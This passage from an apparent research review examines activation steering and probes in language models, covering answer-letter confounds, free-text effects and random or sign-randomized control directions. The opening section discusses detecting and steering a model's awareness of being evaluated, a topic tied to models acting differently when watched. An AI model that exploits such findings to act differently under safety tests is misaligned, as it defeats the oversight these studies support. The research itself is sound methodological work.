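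To get a better label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. Telling the model that it wasn't being evaluated cut the symbol's frequency from 99.7% to 0.1% on the same MMLU questions. This is good evidence that the symbol depends on more than format.

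They then tested probes built from the original model. Directions from contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets. One direction reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe trained on the model's own reasoning had a median AUROC of 0.661.

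The direction from the 16 pairs worked much better for steering than as a probe. On HarmBench, steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's frequency from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. One possible explanation is that the direction influences the symbol but isn't what the model normally uses to decide whether to produce it. Another is that the symbol covers only one kind of evaluation awareness. It appeared more often on prompts that the original model had identified as test questions, but slightly less often on prompts where that model had suspected someone of testing its behaviour. That kind of suspicion matters most in safety tests, and a probe could detect it yet score badly when the symbol is used as the label.

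## Changing the answer format after the vector is fixed

Benchmark formats can confound steering tests as well as probes. Researchers often build a steering vector from questions with lettered options and test it on more questions of the same kind. If a "corrigibility" vector makes the model choose the corrigible option more often, it may have changed how the model processes the content of the options or just made the model more likely to write "B". A researcher can distinguish these explanations by keeping the vector fixed and changing which option each letter labels.

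### A letter bias that survived balanced data

In 2024, Tan and colleagues had already found that the effect of steering still depended on the answer letters after they balanced those letters in 40 datasets. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the questions. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded each model's raw score for the positive answer minus its score for the negative one. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability.

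Tan and colleagues use the term "steerability bias" for the slope's dependence on the letter. Steering was easier towards B on one corrigibility dataset and towards A on a dataset about self-awareness. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", the models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes".

To see what this does to an average, let $s_A$ be the slope on questions where A is the positive answer and $s_B$ the slope where B is. They can be split into two parts:

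$$c=\tfrac12(s_A+s_B),\qquad b=\tfrac12(s_A-s_B)$$

Here $c$ is the part of the effect that follows the meaning of the answer, and $b$ is a constant push towards A. If $c=1$ and $b=1.5$, the slopes are 2.5 and −0.5. The average slope of 1 looks like success even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions. A constant push towards A would also explain why the slopes in weakly steerable datasets often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

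Balancing the data doesn't make $b$ zero, because the push towards A depends on how later layers respond to the vector. A direction for corrigibility need not be exactly perpendicular to every direction that favours A over B, and even a small overlap can matter if the model's output is very sensitive to it. Calibration doesn't help either, because subtracting a fixed amount from one letter's score moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

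The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also built vectors under one set of instructions and used them under another, for example after telling the model that humans were watching it. Datasets that steered well under the original instructions usually steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, although the slopes were lower on average. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other (correlation 0.769). Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour. This is a drawback because people use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

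All of these prompts still ended with the same kind of lettered options, so the results provide little evidence about other answer formats. Tan and colleagues used multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively and earlier work had found that the two formats generally give similar results.

### Moving the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, changed the answer format directly, using a procedure they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation. Their main data came from NormBank, a collection of judgements about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a particular situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for an engineer but expected of a chef. The procedure has four steps:

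1. Show the model a situation with the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, and record the activation just before it answers.
2. Average the differences between matched situations, such as expected minus taboo, to get a vector.
3. Freeze the vector, the layer and the multiplier.
4. Add the vector on new situations with the letters reassigned, for example A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal.

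If the vector works through the meaning "expected", it should now favour A. If it works through the letter, it should still favour C.

Gao and colleagues measured both effects from the same steered answers. For the vector from taboo to expected, the letter effect is how much steering raises the log-probability of C relative to A, regardless of what the letters now mean. The meaning effect is how much steering raises the log-probability of the letter that now means "expected" relative to the letter that now means "taboo". The table gives averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected), after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length.

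| A | B | C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two effects must be equal in the first row, where the letters have their original meanings. The effect there is 4.63, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over the source answer by about 100. A researcher who tested only this mapping would report very strong control over social judgements. Under the other five mappings, the letter effect stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, but the meaning effect fell to between −0.97 and 2.18.

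The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect comes from the letter and how much from the meaning. The six mappings assign every meaning to every letter twice, so a vector that pushed only letters, always by the same amount, would have an average meaning effect of zero, and the reverse holds for one that pushed only meanings. The averages are 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning, which add up to almost exactly the original 4.63. A little over three quarters of the original gain therefore seems to have come from the letters.

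This makes sense given how Gao and colleagues built the vector. "Expected" was always option C in their data, so when the model classified the chef's cooking as expected, its activations just before the answer also encoded the upcoming "C". The average difference therefore contains both the concept and the letter. Standard CAA data randomises the letters, so these figures don't apply directly to vectors built from it.

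### Letter, position in the list or row on the page

In the first experiment, A was always on the top row and C on the bottom, so the vector might have steered the model toward a row instead of a letter. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues combined the six mappings with all six row orders and three sets of identifiers: A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3. They treated C, Z and 3 as equivalent because each comes third in its set. This gave 108 conditions for each vector.

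The table shows how strongly the effect followed the meaning, the identifier and the row in each model. The last two columns give the identifier effect minus the meaning effect, first for the original vector and then for a balanced vector discussed below.

| Model | Meaning | Identifier | Row | Identifier minus meaning | Same, balanced vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 | −0.66 | −2.96 |
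| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.86 |

The identifier mattered more than the row in all four models, and more than the meaning in all but Qwen. The identifier effect carried over to the other sets of identifiers but was much weaker. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with letters to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. So the vector mostly favoured particular letters, with some preference for identifiers at the same position in other familiar sequences.

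A model that didn't follow the new answer key would produce the same pattern even if the vector had no fault, so Gao and colleagues checked that the unsteered models could follow it. They kept only the 62 of 72 combinations of model, mapping and identifiers that passed a comprehension test. The result also held on the 309 pairs of situations that unsteered models had classified correctly under all six letter mappings. The ability to follow the key doesn't explain why Qwen was different, because Gemma also passed all of its comprehension tests.

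### Where the letter enters the vector

Gao and colleagues repeated the remapping test at four depths, using vectors of the same length. Halfway through the models, the meaning effect was on average larger than the letter effect, but three quarters of the way through, the letter effect was much larger. The score under the original mapping was also highest at that depth. Researchers often choose a layer by trying several and keeping the one with the best score, which here would have selected the layer where the gain depended most on the letter.

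Where in the text they took the vector from mattered even more. When they recorded the activations at the end of the situation, before the question and options appeared, the letter effect (a change in probability) fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Making the vector longer, or adding it at the same point it came from, didn't restore the effect. The earlier vector's meaning effect was also tiny (0.007, compared with 0.017 for the later vector), so it wasn't a cleaner version of the concept. The model may not yet have computed a judgement of the behaviour at that point, because the question came later.

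To find which part of the original vector carried the effect, Gao and colleagues used gradients. For a given prompt, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the score of one letter relative to another:

$$g=\nabla_h\,[z(\mathrm{C})-z(\mathrm{A})]$$

Here $h$ is the activation just before the answer and $z$ is the raw score of a letter. They collected gradients from many prompts and found the 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, that captured most of them. The part of the steering vector within those dimensions had 15.4% of its squared length but retained 96.3% of the letter effect, while the part outside them retained 1.0%.

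Some of this concentration is unavoidable because, for small changes, only the part of a vector that lies along the gradients can affect the letters' scores. A vector that worked entirely through meaning could be just as concentrated, so the evidence that this one works through letters comes from the remapping. The gradient experiment does show that most of a steering vector can be irrelevant to its score, so a high cosine similarity with a concept direction doesn't guarantee that the concept produces the gain.

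Gao and colleagues also steered with the average gradient, scaled to the same length. This vector is built to make one letter more likely than another, without using any contrast between taboo and expected situations. Its letter effect was almost twice that of the CAA vector (0.417 against 0.215).

### Exceptions and a balanced vector

Which effect was larger depended on the task. On MNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, the average letter effect across models was larger than the average meaning effect under all five new mappings. Qwen was again the exception, with a larger meaning effect under every new mapping. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger under all five.

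Something other than the task may explain the last result. For Social Chemistry 101, Gao and colleagues used earlier layers in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and the NormBank experiments had found less dependence on letters in earlier layers. The paired examples also described different actions instead of the same action in different situations, so the vectors could contain more information about the actions. Repeating the test at several layers would help separate these explanations.

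In an appendix, Gao and colleagues tested a remedy in which they built a vector under each of the six letter mappings, averaged the six and rescaled the result to the original length. Across the 108 conditions, the identifier effect minus the meaning effect fell from an average of 0.580 to −0.956, so the meaning now had more influence overall, although in Mistral the identifier still had slightly more.

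The balanced vector scored much worse in the original format, where its effect was 1.255, compared with 4.624 for the original vector. This is close to the earlier estimate that meaning accounted for 1.0 of the effect. But when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the balanced vector did better than the original, 3.910 against 2.845. A researcher who compared the two only in the original format would have kept the worse vector. The balanced vector still needs to be tested on mappings other than the six used to build it.

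Gao and colleagues checked whether steering helped the models tell situations apart, for example by rating the chef's cooking as more expected than the engineer's. Compared with random vectors, both kinds of vector slightly reduced the share of pairs ranked correctly in every answer format. Adding the same vector to both situations moves both answers towards "expected", so even a vector that works through meaning may change the answers without helping the model distinguish the situations.

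### Gains that follow some other feature of the answer

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a similar remapping test on function vectors, which come from worked examples of a task such as translating English into Spanish. They gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 70.3%.

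They split the steering effect into a part that followed the right answer and a part that stayed with the label, like $c$ and $b$ above. The first part was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so steering pushed the models slightly away from the right answer. The second was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Function vectors can make these models produce the right word directly, but they didn't help the models choose that word by its label.

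Reassigning letters won't detect every problem of this kind. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vector for Gemma 3 4B built by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on right ones. The vector favoured whichever answer the unsteered model already preferred, whether it was right or wrong. That preference can stay with an answer when its letter changes, so the vector could pass a remapping test despite the confound.

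Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labeled only by which answer the model assigned the higher probability. On the ARC-Challenge science exam, the answer with the highest probe score was still correct 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, while the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability was correct only 50% of the time. A probe for the model's preference can look like a probe for correctness because the model is usually right. This might also explain the correctness direction that Armstrong and colleagues built from the same exam. Testing this requires questions on which the model prefers a wrong answer.

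An "unknown" option creates another way to improve a score. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in which one of the three options says that the answer can't be determined. When the context doesn't settle the question, the bias score is

$$s=r\,(2p-1)$$

where $r$ is the share of questions on which the model names a group and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. A model that names a group less often gets a score closer to zero even if its preference between the groups hasn't changed.

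When Li and colleagues removed a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, this score fell in all 11 question categories. For questions about age, it fell from 0.344 to 0.101 while $r$ fell from 0.979 to 0.652. The drop in $r$ alone would have lowered the score to about 0.23, so it accounts for nearly half of the improvement. On questions where the context did settle the answer, the measured preference for stereotypes fell in only 8 categories and rose for age and religion. In a sample of 1,500 such questions, the intervention wrongly switched 20.8% of the answers to "unknown".

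Steering doesn't always have this effect. Llama-3.2-3B's use of "unknown" barely changed, and its preference score on questions with a clear answer fell in all six categories tested. Reporting $r$ separately lets readers tell the two cases apart.

### When the model writes freely

Most uses of steering involve free text, so a vector that passes the multiple-choice checks may still fail in practice. Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 chat models. They measured the multiple-choice effect as a change in log-probability, and had three language models rate the free text from 0 to 10 for the behaviour each vector is named after. The combined ratings correlated with human scores at 0.927 on a sample of 180 responses.

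| Behaviour | Model | Multiple-choice effect | Free-text effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers in both models but no clear effect on their free text. The sycophancy vector would have seemed useless if judged only on multiple choice, as it did in Panickssery and colleagues' test, but it made the free text more sycophantic on average. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both measures, although the free-text increase was clear only in the larger model.

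The refusal vector seems to affect which of two written answers the model picks, but not whether it refuses a request. A letter bias doesn't explain this difference, because the multiple-choice effects for hallucination and refusal stayed between 94% and 110% of their original size when Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B. Weaker steering in the free-text tests doesn't explain it either, because those tests used a multiplier of 2 and the multiple-choice tests used a multiplier of 1.

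*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also found that multiple-choice results carried over to free text for some behaviours but not others. Its average sycophancy score rose from 1.35 with the vector subtracted to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score, to 2.51. Both experiments therefore provide evidence that the sycophancy vector works in free text, but neither shows that adding a refusal vector makes models refuse more.

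Results for hallucination differ between answer formats. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, so the models were probably just reacting to the disturbance. According to *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), this can happen because strong steering often produces broken text, which a judge may mistake for hallucination. Free text therefore needs a separate coherence check, or damage to the model can be counted as successful steering.

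Multiple-choice and free-text tests agree in other comparisons. Im and Li found that difference of means was the best steering method for most datasets in both formats. They built new vectors from written answers for the free-text tests, so their result supports the method but doesn't show that a vector built from answer letters will work in free text. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also found largely consistent results across the two formats when testing whether a safety constraint weakened steering. It uses multiple choice as a sanity check and free text as the main measure.

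## Comparing a steering vector with random, shuffled and matched directions

As the hallucination scores suggest, a vector can change a model's behaviour just by disturbing its activations. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered one can't show whether that has happened. A better test is to replace the vector with one that lacks the concept and see how much of the effect remains.

### Random directions have effects of their own

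The simplest comparison is with a random vector of the same length. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared the drop in classification accuracy from steering along a probe's direction with the drop from steering along sets of 20 random vectors. The largest drop along the probe's direction was 10.8 times the average random drop on a synthetic task, 2.7 times on SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled by sentiment) and 1.3 times on MNLI. On MNLI, the average random drop was thus about three quarters of the largest drop along the probe's direction. These ratios favour the probe's direction because they compare its largest drop with an average.

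Random directions can also push against the intended effect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), adding vectors from one rating task during another raised the average rating from 3.44 to 4.61, while ten sets of random vectors of the same length lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. When the new task used a different answer format, the real vectors also lowered the rating, to 2.17, so they did no better than random ones.

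Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model as it wrote stories, using a direction for "social" events, which change the relations between characters. At the two largest strengths, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points. At the lower of those strengths, adding the social direction raised the share by 17.13 points compared with no steering, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36. Compared with the random direction, adding it raised the share by 23.70 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.78. Jung and colleagues caution that they used only one random direction, so the drop it caused may be specific to that vector.

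Some random directions have effects that a reader could name. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), between 40% and 72% of the random directions at each layer changed the text consistently enough to pass a stability test, for example by making it "melancholic". Some of the real directions made the model take on its Assistant persona, but none of the random ones did. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence for a vector, but an effect that random directions never produce is much better evidence.

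### What each comparison keeps and removes

| Comparison direction | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | The vector's length | Everything about its direction |
| Random, within the main activation subspace | The few directions in which activations vary most | The contrast between positive and negative examples |
| Sign-randomized pairs | The examples, the pairing and the averaging | The consistent direction from negative to positive |
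| Any of these, matched on KL divergence | How much the vector disturbs unrelated text | Equal length |

A sign-randomized direction is the average of the pair differences after about half of them, chosen at random, have been reversed. Unlike re-pairing, these reversals change the average. Noël's content-free directions for probes are built in a similar way.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes two such comparisons. A random direction drawn to match the activations' pattern of variation tests whether any typical direction would move the output. A direction fitted to shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the real labels.

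No comparison with the directions in the table can distinguish a concept from an artifact that accompanies it in every pair, because sign randomization scrambles both and random directions contain neither. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector for explaining things by analogy that partly encoded the word "Imagine". Xu noticed the problem because strong steering made the output collapse, then removed that word's direction from the vector. The cleaned vector raised a combined quality score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. But the comparison with random vectors would not have revealed the "Imagine" component, since random vectors don't contain it.

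A vector for a neighbouring concept is a stricter comparison. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, required a "Paris" vector to favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" vector to do the opposite, and random vectors to do neither. Across five sizes of Qwen3, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed on held-out data. An artifact shared by both vectors, such as a travel-guide style, shouldn't produce these opposite effects.

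### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. KL divergence measures the disturbance as the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the unsteered probability of token $x$ and $q(x)$ is the steered probability, then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is 0 when steering changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move apart. Researchers measure it on text unrelated to the concept so that it reflects side effects rather than the intended effect.

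Suppose that we add a vector $v$ with a small multiplier $\lambda$. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use the standard approximations for the average divergence $\kappa$ and the change in a behaviour score $s$:

$$\kappa\approx\tfrac12\lambda^2\,v^\top F v,\qquad \Delta s\approx\lambda\,v^\top\nabla s$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a step in each direction. The gradient $\nabla s$ is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), the first expression is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' raw scores. It is a variance because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

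Solving the first equation for $\lambda$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$\Delta s\approx(v^\top\nabla s)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{v^\top F v}}$$

Matching length fixes $\lambda\lVert v\rVert$ but lets $v^\top F v$ vary. Suppose the real vector and a random one both have length 1, but $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 for the real vector and 0.002 for the random one. With a multiplier of 1, the divergences are 0.1 and 0.001. The random vector may do worse in the comparison only because the model barely responds to it. It would need a multiplier of 10 to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector does, which would also make its first-order effect on the behaviour ten times as large.

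The approximation holds only for small steps, so Luo and colleagues measured the divergence directly and adjusted each multiplier until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. The match still depends on the unrelated prompts they chose and on a single steering strength. They found that the effect per unit of $\sqrt\kappa$ changed with strength, so a result at one strength may not hold at another.

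Using a fixed multiplier can also distort comparisons between models. In Wu and colleagues' study, the length of the raw steering vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations they were added to. With a fixed multiplier, steering seemed to be more effective in larger models. When they fixed the dose relative to the activations and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer statistically significant, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase.

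### SteerCheck's 960 comparison directions

Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, built from 128 pairs using the usual CAA method. They compared it with 320 random directions, 320 from the subspace of the eight main directions of variation, and 320 with randomized signs, all at the same divergence. They measured how much each direction changed the model's raw score for the intended answer relative to the alternative. The real vector raised this relative score by 4.232.

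| Comparison | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real vector | Adjusted p | Draws with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

At the threshold of 0.01 set in advance, the vector beat the random and subspace directions but not the sign-randomized ones. The p-value is the number of draws that do at least as well as the real vector, plus one, divided by 321. Four sign-randomized draws did at least as well, so the p-value was 5/321, or 0.0156. With two, it would have been 0.0093 and the vector would have passed, so the result depended on very few draws.

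The four successful draws had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so it isn't surprising that they had a similar effect. Luo and colleagues kept the verdict after discovering this but interpret it more narrowly. The p-value remains valid if, without the concept, each pair difference would be equally likely to point either way, but it isn't based on a comparison with directions that lack the concept.

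The rule also had a requirement for the questions on which steering worked worst. Luo and colleagues used the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which was −1.5. It failed against all three kinds of comparison, meaning the vector did no better on its worst questions than the alternatives did on theirs. Luo and colleagues hadn't measured how reliably this part of the test could detect a good vector, so the failure is weak evidence that the vector is nonspecific.

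### How randomized signs keep the original direction

To see why so many sign-randomized directions resemble the real vector, let $u$ be the real vector scaled to length 1, and let $p_i=d_i\cdot u$ be the part of the pair difference $d_i$ that lies along it. If each of the $n$ pairs gets a random sign $\epsilon_i$, either +1 or −1, the part of the average along $u$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\,p_i$$

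Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $\operatorname{rms}(p_i)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square. The length of the whole sign-randomized vector is about $\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)/\sqrt n$. The cosine is the first quantity divided by the second, so $\sqrt n$ cancels:

$$\operatorname{sd}(\cos)\approx A=\frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

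For the anti-sycophancy vector, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily help, because although random signs cancel most of the differences and leave a short vector, rescaling it to the full dose magnifies its remaining component along the real vector.

If all the pair differences were parallel, $A$ would be 1 and every sign-randomized vector would equal the real one or its negative. The comparison therefore becomes less informative as the pairs become more consistent, which is a problem because researchers want consistent pairs. In simulations for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, $A$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.98, and between 15% and 48% of sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. All 21 combinations used models from two related Qwen series.

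Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines with any such test. Both take only a little arithmetic on the stored activations, without running the model again. They also grouped all 960 directions by cosine with the real vector and averaged the effects:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
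| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 to the real vector has only 9% of its squared length along it, yet such directions produced nearly three quarters of that vector's effect. Outperforming random directions is therefore an easy test to pass, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer this exact vector to a rough approximation of it. However, the groups mix three kinds of direction, and the data come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

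The random directions alone raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the 4.232 increase from adding the real vector. Subtracting the real vector changed the score by −3.898. If part of the real vector's effect were the same regardless of sign, it would remain in the average of these two changes, which is only $(4.232-3.898)/2\approx0.17$. Nearly all of the effect therefore depends on the vector's sign, which is a reason not to subtract a quarter of it as general disturbance.

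### Positive controls, new data and human raters

To check that a vector could pass the full test, Luo and colleagues later ran it on vectors they expected to do better. One switched English text to French and the other made text less toxic. The French vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The toxicity vector, meant as a harder case, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes held when they slightly relaxed the assumption about random signs.

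These tests used exactly eight plus and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs, instead of drawing signs freely. Equal numbers cancel whatever all the differences share, so the resulting directions should retain much less of the real vector than directions made with freely drawn signs. The passes show that the procedure can recognise a strong vector, but the comparison may have been easier for the French vector than for the anti-sycophancy one.

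To test transfer, Luo and colleagues built and tested vectors on a new set of fact-checking claims. In Qwen, adding the vector raised the score for the intended answer by 0.37, but the model didn't choose the right answer significantly more often. In DeepSeek, neither measure showed reliable transfer, and in Gemma 3 27B, the score fell. None of the three models passed the full specificity test.

The original vector may also have encoded an artifact of its training pairs, in which the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes". A vector that made the model contradict the user would appear to reduce sycophancy whenever the user was wrong. A test of this presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. It used two models and two scoring methods. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user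 was wrong. In three of them, it lowered the score when the user was right, as expected if the vector encoded disagreement. In the fourth, Qwen's score rose for both kinds of user, but its accuracy didn't improve.

This test is more useful than the 960 comparison directions for deciding what to call the vector, because it distinguishes correcting the user from opposing the user. A "No" vector could outperform every random direction and still fail this test.

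Three people then rated free-text answers about the same facts. With steering, DeepSeek gave the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, and it did no worse with users who were right. Qwen's improvement was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from none. These results differ from the scores, where Qwen had improved and DeepSeek had seemed merely to oppose users. The automatic judge agreed too poorly with the human raters to settle the matter, and nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit.

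### Controls that average near zero

*How Far Can You Steer?* seems to reach a more favourable conclusion. Raj tested vectors for seven behaviours in four models, steering both towards and away from each behaviour. To choose the strength, Raj used what he calls a behaviour–capability frontier. For each allowed loss of accuracy $\varepsilon$, the frontier gives the multiplier with the largest gain in behaviour that stays within the limit:

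$$\lambda^*=\arg\max_\lambda G(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_k L_k(\lambda)\ge-\varepsilon$$

$G$ is the gain in the intended direction, and $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. The three benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.

With an allowed loss of one percentage point, the rule selected no steering in 32 of 56 cases. Only 9 of the other 24 both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With three points allowed, 40 of 55 did. The rule also didn't protect other abilities. At the three-point limit, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 10 points on average, although most individual drops were within the range of chance.

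Across the 109 distinct steering settings, the real vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on held-out questions. Random directions of equal length, random directions matched on KL divergence and sign-randomized directions all had average effects close to zero. Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions.

The average doesn't show how close the best comparison directions came to the real vector. For each setting, Raj drew 20 directions of each kind and checked whether the real vector beat their 97.5th percentile. The table gives the share of settings where it did.

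| Model | Random, equal length | Random, equal KL divergence | Sign-randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.7% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| All settings | 96.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% |

Matching the divergence made random directions harder to beat, as the small-step formula suggests it can. Sign-randomized directions were the hardest to beat overall, which Luo and colleagues also found.

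The two studies don't conflict, because sign randomization almost automatically produces an average effect near zero. Every set of signs is as likely as its opposite, and opposite vectors have roughly opposite effects, so even large effects cancel in the average. The cosines in *SteerCheck* averaged near zero but were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1. About one draw in twenty was a near-copy of the real vector, with a cosine above 0.9 and nearly the full effect, and about as many pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

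Averaging over both steering directions can also hide a general disturbance. Suppose every random vector lowered sycophancy by 0.05. Under Raj's measure, this would be a loss of 0.05 when the aim was to raise sycophancy and a gain of 0.05 when the aim was to lower it. With equal numbers of each, the average would be zero. Jung and colleagues' random direction had this kind of one-sided effect, and they could see it because they reported the change itself.

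Raj's results are good evidence that the learned vectors usually do more than random ones at the same dose, but weaker evidence that they outperform other directions the same pairs could have produced, especially in Llama 3.1. Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive because 20 draws are too few for a precise test. Publishing $A$ for each setting would show how much of Llama 3.1's 53.1% comes from near-copies.

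### Prompting as a baseline without a vector

Developers can also change a model's behavior by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction. Another model rated how well each response included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score, from 0 to 2, was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a failure on any of them lowered it sharply.

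Prompting scored 0.894 on average, against 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors, even though the researchers tuned each vector's strength separately for every concept. Their own method, ReFT-r1, which trains a direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, scored 0.543. The difference-of-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts in text, with an average AUROC of 0.942, but a classifier based on word counts reached 0.914.

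The training data may have put difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones, so subtracting one average from the other also captures differences between the two models' writing styles. The low steering score is good evidence of how the method performs on this data, but it might do better if the positive and negative examples came from the same source.

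Prompting still beats steering in some newer tests. In Xu's study of analogies, asking for an analogy worked better than steering in all seven models. But *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that a method trained to imitate how prompts change a model's activations beat prompting on two parts of AxBench. On one of them, its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes a prompted baseline with its six steering methods.

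Comparing the vector with a prompt tests whether the vector is useful, not whether it encodes the concept. A vector may encode the concept accurately and still perform worse than a prompt, or it may outperform the prompt through an artifact. To learn more about specificity, researchers can adjust the vector and the prompt until they change the target behaviour equally, then measure what else each changes.

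## Whether behaviour can single out one direction

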